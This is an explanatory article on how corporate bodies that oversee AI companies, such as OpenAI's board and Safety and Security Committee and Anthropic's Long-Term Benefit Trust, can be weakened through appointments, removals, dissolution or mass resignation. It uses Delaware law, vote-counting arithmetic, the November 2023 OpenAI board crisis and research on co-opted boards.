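# How AI oversight bodies are neutralized through membership changes, dissolution and mass resignation

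## What AI oversight bodies are and who controls their membership

An AI oversight body is a council, committee, board or trust meant to check a company's decisions about artificial intelligence, such as whether to release a new model. Some of these bodies can only give advice. Others can stop or delay a decision, and a few can replace the company's directors. Companies have mostly set up these bodies and picked the first members themselves, so a body's strength in a conflict depends heavily on who can appoint, replace and dismiss its members.

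Two of the best-known AI oversight bodies were only advisory: Google's external AI council of 2019, which the company dissolved, and the ethics board of the Taser maker Axon, most of whose members resigned in 2022. Each company was free to reject its body's recommendations. These cases show how oversight bodies end, but not what happens to a binding veto, because neither body had one. The main evidence on binding vetoes comes from OpenAI.

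### Advisory councils, board committees and controlling bodies

An outside advisory council is a panel of academics, former officials or campaigners whom a company invites to comment on its work. Its standing usually rests on an announcement and perhaps some terms of reference that the company wrote. The company chooses the members, decides whether to pay them, and can end the arrangement at any time. For example, the bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, let the board appoint anyone it wished to an advisory committee, but the committee could only make recommendations and carry out the board's decisions under supervision. Members of an advisory council still have their reputations and can speak out or leave.

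A committee of the board of directors has a different legal status because its members are directors and can use the board's own power. That power comes from a board resolution or the bylaws, sometimes backed by a contract. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of a model, has both a board resolution and a contract. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI traces the committee's authority to a written consent of the nonprofit's board from September 2024 and provides for a contract with OpenAI's business. The full board appoints a committee's members, sets their pay as directors and can remove them from the committee. A committee is therefore well placed to resist management, but not a majority of its own board.

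The strongest bodies sit above the company and choose its directors. There are two prominent examples, and they work differently.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, which became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public mission as well as returns for investors) in October 2025. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives its board the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and the power to remove them. Under the memorandum, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares, and it must warn the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to any charter change that would end its right to appoint directors. This control is very firm on paper, but the two boards overlap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except the SSC's chair was also to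 sit on the Group's board after the restructuring, so all but one of the people with the power to dismiss the Group's directors would be Group directors themselves. A second Foundation director was due to leave the Group's board within a year.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who, according to the company, hold no financial stake in it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who worked on the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds its own class of shares, Class T, which at first let it elect one of five directors, later two, and then three. Anthropic reported that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. The trustees influence model releases indirectly, by selecting directors and giving advice, but do not approve releases.

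Anthropic chose the first trustees. Sitting trustees choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call a kind of failsafe. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing of October 2026 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

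### What Delaware law allows

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statute supplies the rules wherever their own documents do not. (An advisory council falls outside these rules, as it has no place in the corporate structure.)

**Committees.** Section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows a board to create committees of one or more directors. A committee can exercise the board's full authority as far as the resolution or bylaws allow, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve a matter on which stockholders must vote. A company that wants an outside expert on a committee with real power must therefore first make that person a director. The section contains no special procedure for dismissing a committee member. OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors then in office choose any method of dismissal, so a director could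 lose a committee seat and remain on the board.

In a corporation with stock, the holders of a majority of the voting shares may remove a director with or without cause. But if the directors serve staggered terms, with one group up for election each year, shareholders may remove them only for cause, meaning on stated grounds such as misconduct and not for disagreement, unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can vote to remove that director without cause. Ordinary investors in Anthropic therefore cannot, without cause, vote out a director whom the trust has chosen.

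**Vacancies.** Under section 223 of the Delaware Code, unless a company's documents provide otherwise, the directors still in office fill empty seats by majority vote, even if too few of them remain to hold a valid board meeting. A sole remaining director can do it alone, so if eight of nine directors resign, the ninth may choose all eight replacements. The same rule covers newly created seats, so a majority can also reduce its critics' share of the votes by enlarging the board. When the remaining directors make up less than half of the whole board, stockholders with at least a tenth of the voting stock can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order an election. If a seat belongs to a special class of shares, the remaining directors whom that class elected fill it.

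A **quorum** is the number of members who must take part for a body's decisions to count. A board's quorum is normally a majority of the total number of directors, though the bylaws can lower it to a third, and a majority of the directors present decides. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum and three of them can carry a vote. By law, a committee's quorum is based only on the directors *then serving*, so the committee can keep acting as members resign, until none are left. A committee of four needs three members to act, but if two resign, the remaining two can act by themselves.

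The outcome then depends on what may be called the default rule, which determines whether a release goes ahead or waits when the body cannot decide. An empty committee blocks a release if the company needs the committee's approval, but not if the committee has only a power to object. The corporation statute does not supply this rule, so the body's own resolution or contract has to set it.

A nonprofit has no stockholders to elect or remove its directors. Under Delaware law, "members" take their place. If a nonprofit's documents set no conditions for membership, section 102 of the Delaware Code defines the members as whoever is entitled to elect the governing body. Proskauer's *Recent changes in Delaware law governing not-for-profit corporations* (2011) traces this rule to a 2010 savings clause, which also keeps a nonprofit and its acts valid if it has no members.

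OpenAI's founding documents gave its directors control over who sat on the board. The 2015 certificate of incorporation said the corporation "shall not have any members", while the bylaws adopted a month later made the directors themselves the members. These provisions are hard to reconcile, but their practical effect was that the directors elected one another every year, could set the size of the board anywhere from one to seven, could remove a colleague with or without cause, and were the only people who could amend the bylaws.

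The directors could act as the board without a meeting only if all of them consented in writing. Acting as members, however, the same people could make decisions without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them signed to win a vote at a full meeting. On a board of seven, four directors could have removed the other three this way. OpenAI must have changed at least the limit on the board's size since then, because *Our structure* lists eight directors.

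A board that chooses its own members is hard for investors to capture, since no outsider can vote them out, but it gives a minority of directors almost no protection against the majority. A director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide whether a removal or appointment was valid, although where the bylaws allow removal without cause, those who voted for it need not have given a reason. The state's attorney general can also intervene on behalf of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

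### Overriding a body and neutralizing it

Overriding an oversight body means openly defying its binding decision. A company can ignore an advisory body but cannot override it in this sense, because the body's decisions are not binding. Neutralizing a body means leaving it unable or unwilling to use its power, without overriding it. A body can be neutralized even if nobody intended it.

Overriding an oversight body leaves clear evidence that the company acted against the body's decision, and it may also breach a contract or a promise to a regulator. Changing the body's membership usually requires only the appointment powers that directors or stockholders already hold, and the wording of the body's mandate can stay the same.

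An AI oversight body can be neutralized in four main ways. Whoever controls the seats can fill them with people likely to agree with management or remove members who disagree. A company can reconstitute the body, replacing most or all of its members while the body continues to exist. It can dissolve the body, or let it lapse without deciding to abolish it, by letting terms expire, leaving seats empty or no longer holding meetings. It can also take actions that the body's members will not endorse, leading them to resign.

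### Judging a particular case

Five questions help to separate neutralization from ordinary turnover.

1. **Had the body objected to something?** A blocked release or a critical report shortly before the change supplies a possible motive. Silence is weaker evidence in the other direction, because most of these bodies deliberate in private and an objection may never have become public.

2. **Who started the change?** A director who leaves for a new job is in a different position from one whom the chief executive wanted gone. It matters as much who proposed the replacements.

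3. **Did its powers survive?** This is the easiest question to settle where the resolution, contract or charter is public, since anyone can compare the text before and after. For a body that rests on an announcement there may be no text to compare.

4. **Are the new members independent?** An independent director is one who is not an employee and has no tie judged to compromise their judgment. Someone has to do the judging, and under California's memorandum it is OpenAI Group's own board that does so for its members. A formally independent director may also be a co-opted one, meaning a director who joined after the current chief executive took office and who may owe the seat partly to that person's goodwill.

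5. **What did it decide afterwards?** A body that still delays releases under new members has plainly not lost its force. This would be the best evidence of all, and it is the hardest to get. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, asked the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever halted or modified a release, and Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

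Even good answers to these questions leave intent uncertain. When directors can remove a colleague without cause, the removal rule does not require them to record why, and the reasons companies do give are often plausible. Terms end, people develop conflicts of interest, and a board that has grown may want skills it lacked. Outsiders cannot distinguish a trustee whose one-year term runs out after a quarrel from one who had planned to serve a single year. Some bodies also work badly because of internal problems, and a company acting in good faith would then also remove many of its members after a dispute.

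A change of members does not always favor management. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A count of appointments would not distinguish his from that of a chief executive's old friend. Firmer evidence about motive, such as internal messages or sworn testimony, usually becomes public only when somebody sues or orders an investigation.

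## Appointing friendly members and removing critics

Suppose a safety committee of five is about to block the release of a model by 3 votes to 2. If the chief executive replaces one of the three critics with a friend, the vote becomes 3 to 2 in favor of release.

Removing one critic without naming a successor leaves a 2–2 tie, and the default rule then decides whether the release waits.

A company can also leave the critics in place and enlarge the committee. Take a body of *n* members, of whom *f* are friendly to management. Adding *a* more friendly members gives management *f + a* votes out of *n + a*. That is a majority when 2(*f + a*) is greater than *n + a*, which simplifies to:

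*a* > *n* − 2*f*

The right-hand side is the critics' lead over the friendly members. On the committee of five, that lead is one vote, so adding one friendly member produces a tie and adding two gives management 4 of 7 votes. Removing critics takes the same number of moves as adding friendly members. Replacing a critic with a friendly member has the same effect as two moves, because the critics lose a vote and the friendly side gains one.

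| Change to the committee | Friendly | Critical | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | Release blocked |
| Replace one critic | 3 | 2 | Release goes ahead |
| Remove one critic | 2 | 2 | Default rule decides |
| Remove two critics | 2 | 1 | Release goes ahead |
| Add one friendly member | 3 | 3 | Default rule decides |
| Add two friendly members | 4 | 3 | Release goes ahead |

A wide lead is much harder to overturn. If only two of a body's nine members were friendly, management would have to add six more friendly members or replace three of the others to gain a majority, and either would be difficult to pass off as routine turnover.

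Members can change their minds, and a chief executive can misjudge who is a friend. Both happened at OpenAI in 2023. In the account above, each member's vote is fixed, which leaves out these possibilities.

### OpenAI's board before November 2023

The board of the OpenAI nonprofit could dismiss the company's chief executive. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes the board as answerable only to itself. The board began 2023 with nine directors, but three left that year: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, who worked for Elon Musk's companies. The board did not replace them.

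That left three insiders and three outsiders. The insiders were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

Much of the evidence about this board comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, alleges that the others turned to making money without his knowledge, as Fortune (2026) reported during the trial. The testimony is sworn, but Musk's lawyers chose which parts of several recorded depositions to play to the jury.

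Trial testimony does show that relations between Altman and the board were bad before anyone discussed removing Toner. Zilis testified that the entire board had complained that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the directors, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which reproduces a Business Insider report. Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products. She also objected to the release of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that examined risky models before release. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports her testimony that Altman had told the directors the model did not need a review.

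Sutskever included the GPT-4 Turbo episode in a memo criticizing Altman, relying on what Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had told him. But he conceded under oath in October 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner's research center published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with two colleagues on how governments and companies can show that their promises about AI are sincere. It mentioned complaints that users could get around the safety controls on OpenAI's products, and compared OpenAI unfavorably with its competitor Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot until after ChatGPT came out.

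Altman met Toner to discuss the paper, according to an email seen by the New York Times and described in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner testified that Altman was worried about its content because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. She defended the paper but later apologized to the board for not foreseeing how people might read it.

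Altman then tried to remove Toner from the board. According to the New Yorker, which first reported the attempt in detail, he approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. When they compared notes, some concluded that he had falsely told them that other directors supported her removal. Business Insider's *We now have more details on what the heck happened at OpenAI* says the attempt backfired.

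Toner has made the same accusation in her own name. She said in a podcast interview that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In her testimony, she listed his "manipulation of board processes" among the board's reasons for dismissing him.

Altman's side admits the attempt but denies the deception. The Decoder reports that he called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and saw the argument as a normal, healthy boardroom debate. He considered some directors inexperienced and intimidated by their responsibilities. Sutskever, who voted to remove him, partly agreed, testifying that the board had rushed the dismissal because it was inexperienced in board matters.

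Toner said that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when he began lobbying against her, but he may not have known. Sutskever sent his 52-page memo only to the three outside directors, because he thought that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. If the secrecy held, Altman was not trying to prevent his dismissal. He would still have had a reason to want a less critical board, since he had been arguing with this one for months.

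### Would her removal have given Altman control?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued at the time that the paper was a pretext for expelling Toner. In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, Gwern reasons that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors one after another until he had a "full, perpetual board majority." In Gwern's view, both sides understood the stakes, which is why they had been unable to agree on anyone to fill the empty seats.

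The argument has two steps, and each depends on votes that Altman may not have had.

Altman first had to remove her. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, which may have changed by 2023, required a majority of the directors present at a meeting to remove a director. With all six present, Altman needed four votes. A split between the three insiders and the three outsiders would have been a tie, which would have left her on the board.

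It would not have helped him if Toner had abstained, because she would still have counted as present. If she had left the room, three votes from the remaining five members would have been enough, but the bylaws did not require her to leave. The insiders could not have met by themselves either, because a six-member board needed four members for a quorum. A written vote without a meeting also needed four signatures.

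So Altman needed the support of McCauley or D'Angelo even if all the insiders backed him. This fits the reports that he lobbied directors individually. It is also a serious objection to the idea that Toner was one vote from expulsion. But a director can resign without a vote, and Gwern's argument holds equally well if embarrassment over the paper had persuaded her to resign, or had persuaded one outsider that she should.

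The second step was to fill the seats that the deadlock had kept empty. With Toner gone, the insiders would have led 3 to 2. Restoring the board to nine would have meant appointing four new directors and, if all four were friendly, a majority of 7 to 2. Because the directors elected one another every year, the majority could also have replaced McCauley and D'Angelo at the next election. This is the strongest part of Gwern's case, since even a brief majority on a board that elects itself can make itself permanent.

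The argument depends on Sutskever's vote, however. If he had sided with McCauley and D'Angelo, the five directors remaining without Toner would have split 3 to 2 against Altman, enough to dismiss him. Gwern allowed for this by referring to the votes Altman "(thought he) had." The argument still holds as an account of what Altman may have been aiming at, but if Sutskever was no longer a friendly vote, it fails as a prediction of what would have happened.

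A more modest outcome would still have protected Altman. If Sutskever had agreed to Toner's departure and then, in good faith, to a well-qualified successor who turned out to be loyal to Altman, a motion to dismiss him would have failed 3–3. With Toner still on the board, it passed with four votes out of six.

### Sutskever's testimony

In a deposition on October 1, 2025, in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had talked with anyone about asking Toner to leave the board. Sutskever said he had, at least with Altman, but did not remember the specifics. When asked whether he had supported the idea, he replied, "at least at one point, I expressed support."

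This sworn testimony is the best evidence that Altman had a realistic chance of removing Helen Toner. It confirms that he and another director discussed removing her, and that the director agreed for a time. It does not confirm that Altman lied to anyone, and Sutskever did not describe a plan to take over the board.

Later in the deposition, he confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that he had been waiting for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow it to replace Altman. He explained that the dynamics he had been waiting for were "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." The moment came after board members left in quick succession, for reasons he no longer remembered. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until then.

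Friendly members can neutralize an oversight body without ever casting a vote. A director who believed that the chief executive should go said nothing formal for a year because he expected to lose the vote. No motion failed during that time and no minutes would have recorded a dispute, so an outsider would have seen no sign of conflict, although one member thought the board unable to act.

The testimony shows that Altman's opponents were counting seats too. They gained their majority through turnover they had apparently not arranged. Sutskever did not name the departed directors he had regarded as Altman's friends. Zilis, for one, testified that she considered Altman a friend but had doubts about his candor, so friendship would not necessarily have decided her vote.

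Sutskever held back support for Altman but agreed, at least once, to remove one of Altman's critics, so it would have been a mistake to count him as either a friend or a critic. Altman seems to have made that mistake. On November 17, 2023, Sutskever joined the three outside directors in voting to dismiss Altman, although Altman returned within days.

This witness's testimony warrants caution because he was recalling events from two years earlier and had forgotten many details. He had not checked the secondhand claims in his memo, and said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge." He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those ties would more likely have led him to protect OpenAI than to embarrass it, which makes his admissions about the board more credible.

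### Can a company fairly ask a critical director to leave?

There are reasonable arguments against directors publishing criticism of their own company. Directors see confidential information and can raise objections in the boardroom, where they have a vote. Readers give a director's published criticism extra weight because they assume she knows more than she can print, and a regulator investigating the company may take an interest in it. Other directors may also become less frank if they expect a colleague to write about the company.

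Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article. His opinion carries some weight because he wanted Altman dismissed and had no obvious reason to invent a complaint against Toner. But he remembered little about the paper except that it praised Anthropic.

OpenAI's lawyer also asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization with links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. A tie to a competitor can be a good reason to replace a director, but this one was indirect, and OpenAI had accepted a closer one in the past, when Karnofsky himself served on its board. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives discussing Toner in November 2023 had wanted to distance the company from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which Open Philanthropy was prominent.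 If so, they objected more to her associations than to her paper.

However, OpenAI's directors were responsible for a charitable mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. A director could reasonably believe that an honest comparison of safety practices served that mission even if it embarrassed the business. OpenAI had also appointed a working policy researcher and could have expected her to publish on AI policy. The board could have dealt with the problem and kept her as a director by asking for advance notice of any paper that discussed the company.

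Whether a chief executive has grounds to remove a director is a separate question from how he goes about it. As a director, Altman had the right to propose Toner's removal openly to the full board and let her respond. However bad the paper was, it would not have been legitimate to tell one director falsely that another had already agreed. Altman's side and Toner still disagree about whether he did that.

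The choice of Toner's successor would have been the best test of Altman's motive. If he objected only to her conduct, he could have let the outside directors pick her replacement, which would have kept the balance of the board the same. Insisting on his own candidate would have supported Gwern's reading. There is strong evidence that Altman tried to remove a critic, but the claim that he did it to gain lasting control is still an inference from the number of directors on each side.

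### What research on ordinary companies shows

Few chief executives have to remove a critic this way, because directors retire and the chief executive has a say in who replaces them. After some years, most of the board may be co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office.

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of co-opted directors on the boards of a sample of large listed US companies from 1996 to 2010. Where the share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. They were also paid more, without a correspondingly closer link between pay and results, and their companies invested more.

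They then compared the usual measure of a board's independence, the share of independent directors, with one that counted only independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive arrived. The second measure better predicted how closely the board supervised management.

Successful chief executives, however, stay longer and so outlast more directors. A board may keep them because of past success rather than loyalty. The study controlled for tenure, but a company's unobserved reasons for keeping its chief executive are hard to separate from the effect of its board's makeup.

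Vikramaditya Khanna, E. Han Kim and Yao Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, later found a similar pattern for fraud, which was more likely where the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Ties from school, earlier jobs or social clubs had no significant effect. If that is right, whether the chief executive appointed a director may matter more than whether they were already friends.

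The closest parallel to a safety committee is the audit committee, a small group of directors who check the company's accounts using information mostly from management. *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees* (Cory Cassell, Linda Myers and colleagues, 2018) found that misstatements were more common when more of the committee's members had joined the board under the current chief executive. US rules already required these committees to consist of independent directors, so formal independence did not eliminate the problem.

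Shareholders can do better with a friendly board than a hostile one, according to Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In the model, a chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also gives it better grounds to interfere. The chief executive therefore withholds information from a hostile board, while directors who supervise less hear more. The model describes something like Toner's experience. She testified that she "was used to the board not being informed about things," and a safety committee that cannot get test results has little basis for its decisions. But the benefit in the model comes mainly from advice. A committee with a veto has to be willing to use what it learns against management, and a company can deal with secrecy more directly by giving the committee a right to the information.

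These findings probably apply to safety committees in direction, but there is no good basis for assuming effects of the same size. Misstated accounts often come to light when a company corrects them, whereas an unwise decision to release a model may leave no trace if nothing goes wrong. The few safety committees that exist also seldom publish their votes, so researchers have no comparable set of failures to count. Directors on these committees may want to protect their professional reputations outside the company, which could make them less deferential than the average co-opted director, but there is no good data on this either.

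OpenAI's board shows the risk of applying the measure to individuals. Altman became chief executive in 2019. Of the five people who sat with him on the board in November 2023, only Helen Toner had joined after he took that job and so counted as co-opted.

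## Replacing a board after it clashes with management

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the OpenAI nonprofit's six directors (Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman from the board. Five days later, Altman was returning to his job and all four except D'Angelo were giving up their seats. The directors had reversed the decision themselves after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Nobody had defied the decision, and the board had kept all its legal powers.

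### From the vote to the settlement

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities," Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI declined to answer questions about the alleged lack of candor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The directors made Mira Murati interim chief executive. Brockman quit in protest, and Murati was soon trying to rehire Altman.

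McCauley testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both. He was very unhappy about the idea but recalled that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more open to it. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

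On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged to invest up to $13 billion in OpenAI, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research group. It promised to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

The staff letter began to circulate on Monday, and by the end of the day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed it, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Mobile World Live reported that they also proposed two independent directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, who had left the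 board earlier that year. Lower counts, such as the more than 730 in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, probably date from earlier in the day. The Associated Press saw a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signer worked at OpenAI.

Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. That left three directors holding out. Some of OpenAI's investors were looking into legal action against them, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really leave.

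On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave, D'Angelo would stay, and Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers would join, with Taylor as chair. Shear wrote that this path "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved," according to Fortune (2023).

### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

The directors' legal right to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, and the law firm that later reviewed the affair found that they had acted within their "broad discretion." Outsiders could not vote the directors out, but employees and investors could leave, or threaten to, until the directors had little left to govern.

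OpenAI depended on people and resources that the board did not control. Its researchers could resign, Microsoft supplied much of its money and computing power, and its customers could switch to a competitor. By Monday, some customers were asking Anthropic and Cohere about switching.

A threat by hundreds of people to resign is often not credible, because each of them would give up a salary without knowing whether the others would follow. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, because an employee who left could expect a job under the same chief executive, and probably alongside the same colleagues.

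Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the time that he would back Altman at either company. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at the 2026 trial he denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. An offer of that size put the directors under great pressure whether or not Nadella demanded anything. He also testified that he had feared a mass departure, which he thought would be bad for both companies.

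The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much the staff trusted Altman. Sutskever had told the outside directors that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying," but he still signed. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Others may have signed out of loyalty, or because everyone around them had. Money may also have mattered. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million.

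It is unclear how many employees would have carried out their threat to resign. Altman told the staff on November 29 that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so the directors gave way without anyone having to leave.

Sutskever had sent his memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. The secrecy probably helped the vote succeed, but the directors had prepared no public case to present to the staff, Microsoft or the press afterwards. Nadella testified that they never gave him an explanation and that he guessed at "jealousies" or poor communication. He called the episode "amateur city," The American Bazaar reported.

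The directors may not have been able to publish much. A detailed accusation might have exposed employees who had complained in confidence, and Altman could have sued. The evidence was also weaker than the length of the 52-page memo suggests. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not know whether the directors had followed his suggestions about whom else to interview.

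Murati was the main source for the case against Altman, but she spent her few days as interim chief executive trying to bring him back. In testimony played at the trial, she said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The staff might have seen the dismissal differently if she had said this publicly in November 2023.

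Sutskever explained the lack of preparation by saying that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way." If the other directors thought the same, they had no plan for a revolt because they did not foresee one. His complaint that the process was rushed fits this account. More time would have let the directors interview witnesses, hear Altman's answer and gauge Microsoft's reaction, but it would also have given Altman more time to learn of the plan, which was the danger they most wanted to avoid.

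### The argument over destroying the company

Sutskever testified that, at a meeting after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than that. His own answer in November 2023 was "definitely 'No,'" though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her.

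Toner's reply is defensible as a statement about a charity, because the directors would have had no duty to keep the company alive if it had become a danger to its charitable mission. But the reply gave the executives no reason to stay, and the board needed their cooperation more than anyone else's.

Her position had a more serious weakness. The employees were threatening to move to Microsoft together, so closing OpenAI would probably not have stopped their work. They would have continued it at a company that answers to its shareholders and has no nonprofit board above it.

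Whether to hold out therefore depended on how likely the staff were to leave and how bad that would be. Suppose a director scores OpenAI surviving without Altman at 100, his return under a new board at 40, and a mass departure to Microsoft at 0. Holding out is then better only if the chance of a mass departure is below 60 percent. With 97 percent of the staff signed up and jobs waiting for them, few people would have put the chance that low. But if the director scores a mass departure at 50, above Altman's return, holding out is better however likely the departure is.

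The scores are invented, but they help show where Toner and Sutskever disagreed. Toner's reply implies that the end of OpenAI might have been better than the alternative. Sutskever thought it was clearly worse, so the letter gave him a good reason to change sides.

### Who chose the new directors

| Date | Directors of the OpenAI nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Before November 17, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
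| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the settlement | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

The settlement was a partial victory for Altman. He and Brockman returned to the company without their board seats, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened. D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on. The old directors had some bargaining power because outsiders could not appoint their successors. Taylor and Summers could join only if the departing directors approved them or resigned and left the choice to D'Angelo.

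Management's side still had considerable influence. Taylor was one of the two people the staff had asked for, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describes Nadella as instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. According to California Insider, Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had confirmed on the stand that he personally vetted and approved the new directors.

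Toberoff was paraphrasing and arguing his client's case, so his version deserves some caution. McCauley testified that when she joined in 2018, she believed OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors." Yet even in the milder account, its largest investor offered the staff jobs during the board's first major conflict with management and then helped choose the next directors.

The share of co-opted directors also rose, from one of the five who sat with Altman before the dismissal to five of six in March 2024 (all but D'Angelo). The later figure probably overstates Altman's influence. He was not on the board that recruited the last three, so they were not his personal choices in the way a long-serving chief executive's directors often are.

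Of the six directors at the start of November 2023, only D'Angelo and Altman were on the board in March 2024. Taylor was still its chair when he testified in May 2026.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board chose Taylor and Summers to oversee the review, and they hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, not the report itself.

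WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It found that their public statement had accurately explained their decision and reasons. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale criticized them for acting quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

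Each side can find support in this. The directors had given their real reasons, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith. But those reasons may still have been wrong, and the published summary does not settle whether Altman had misled them. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal is also weaker than it may sound, because a board can have good grounds to replace a chief executive whom it is not obliged to replace.

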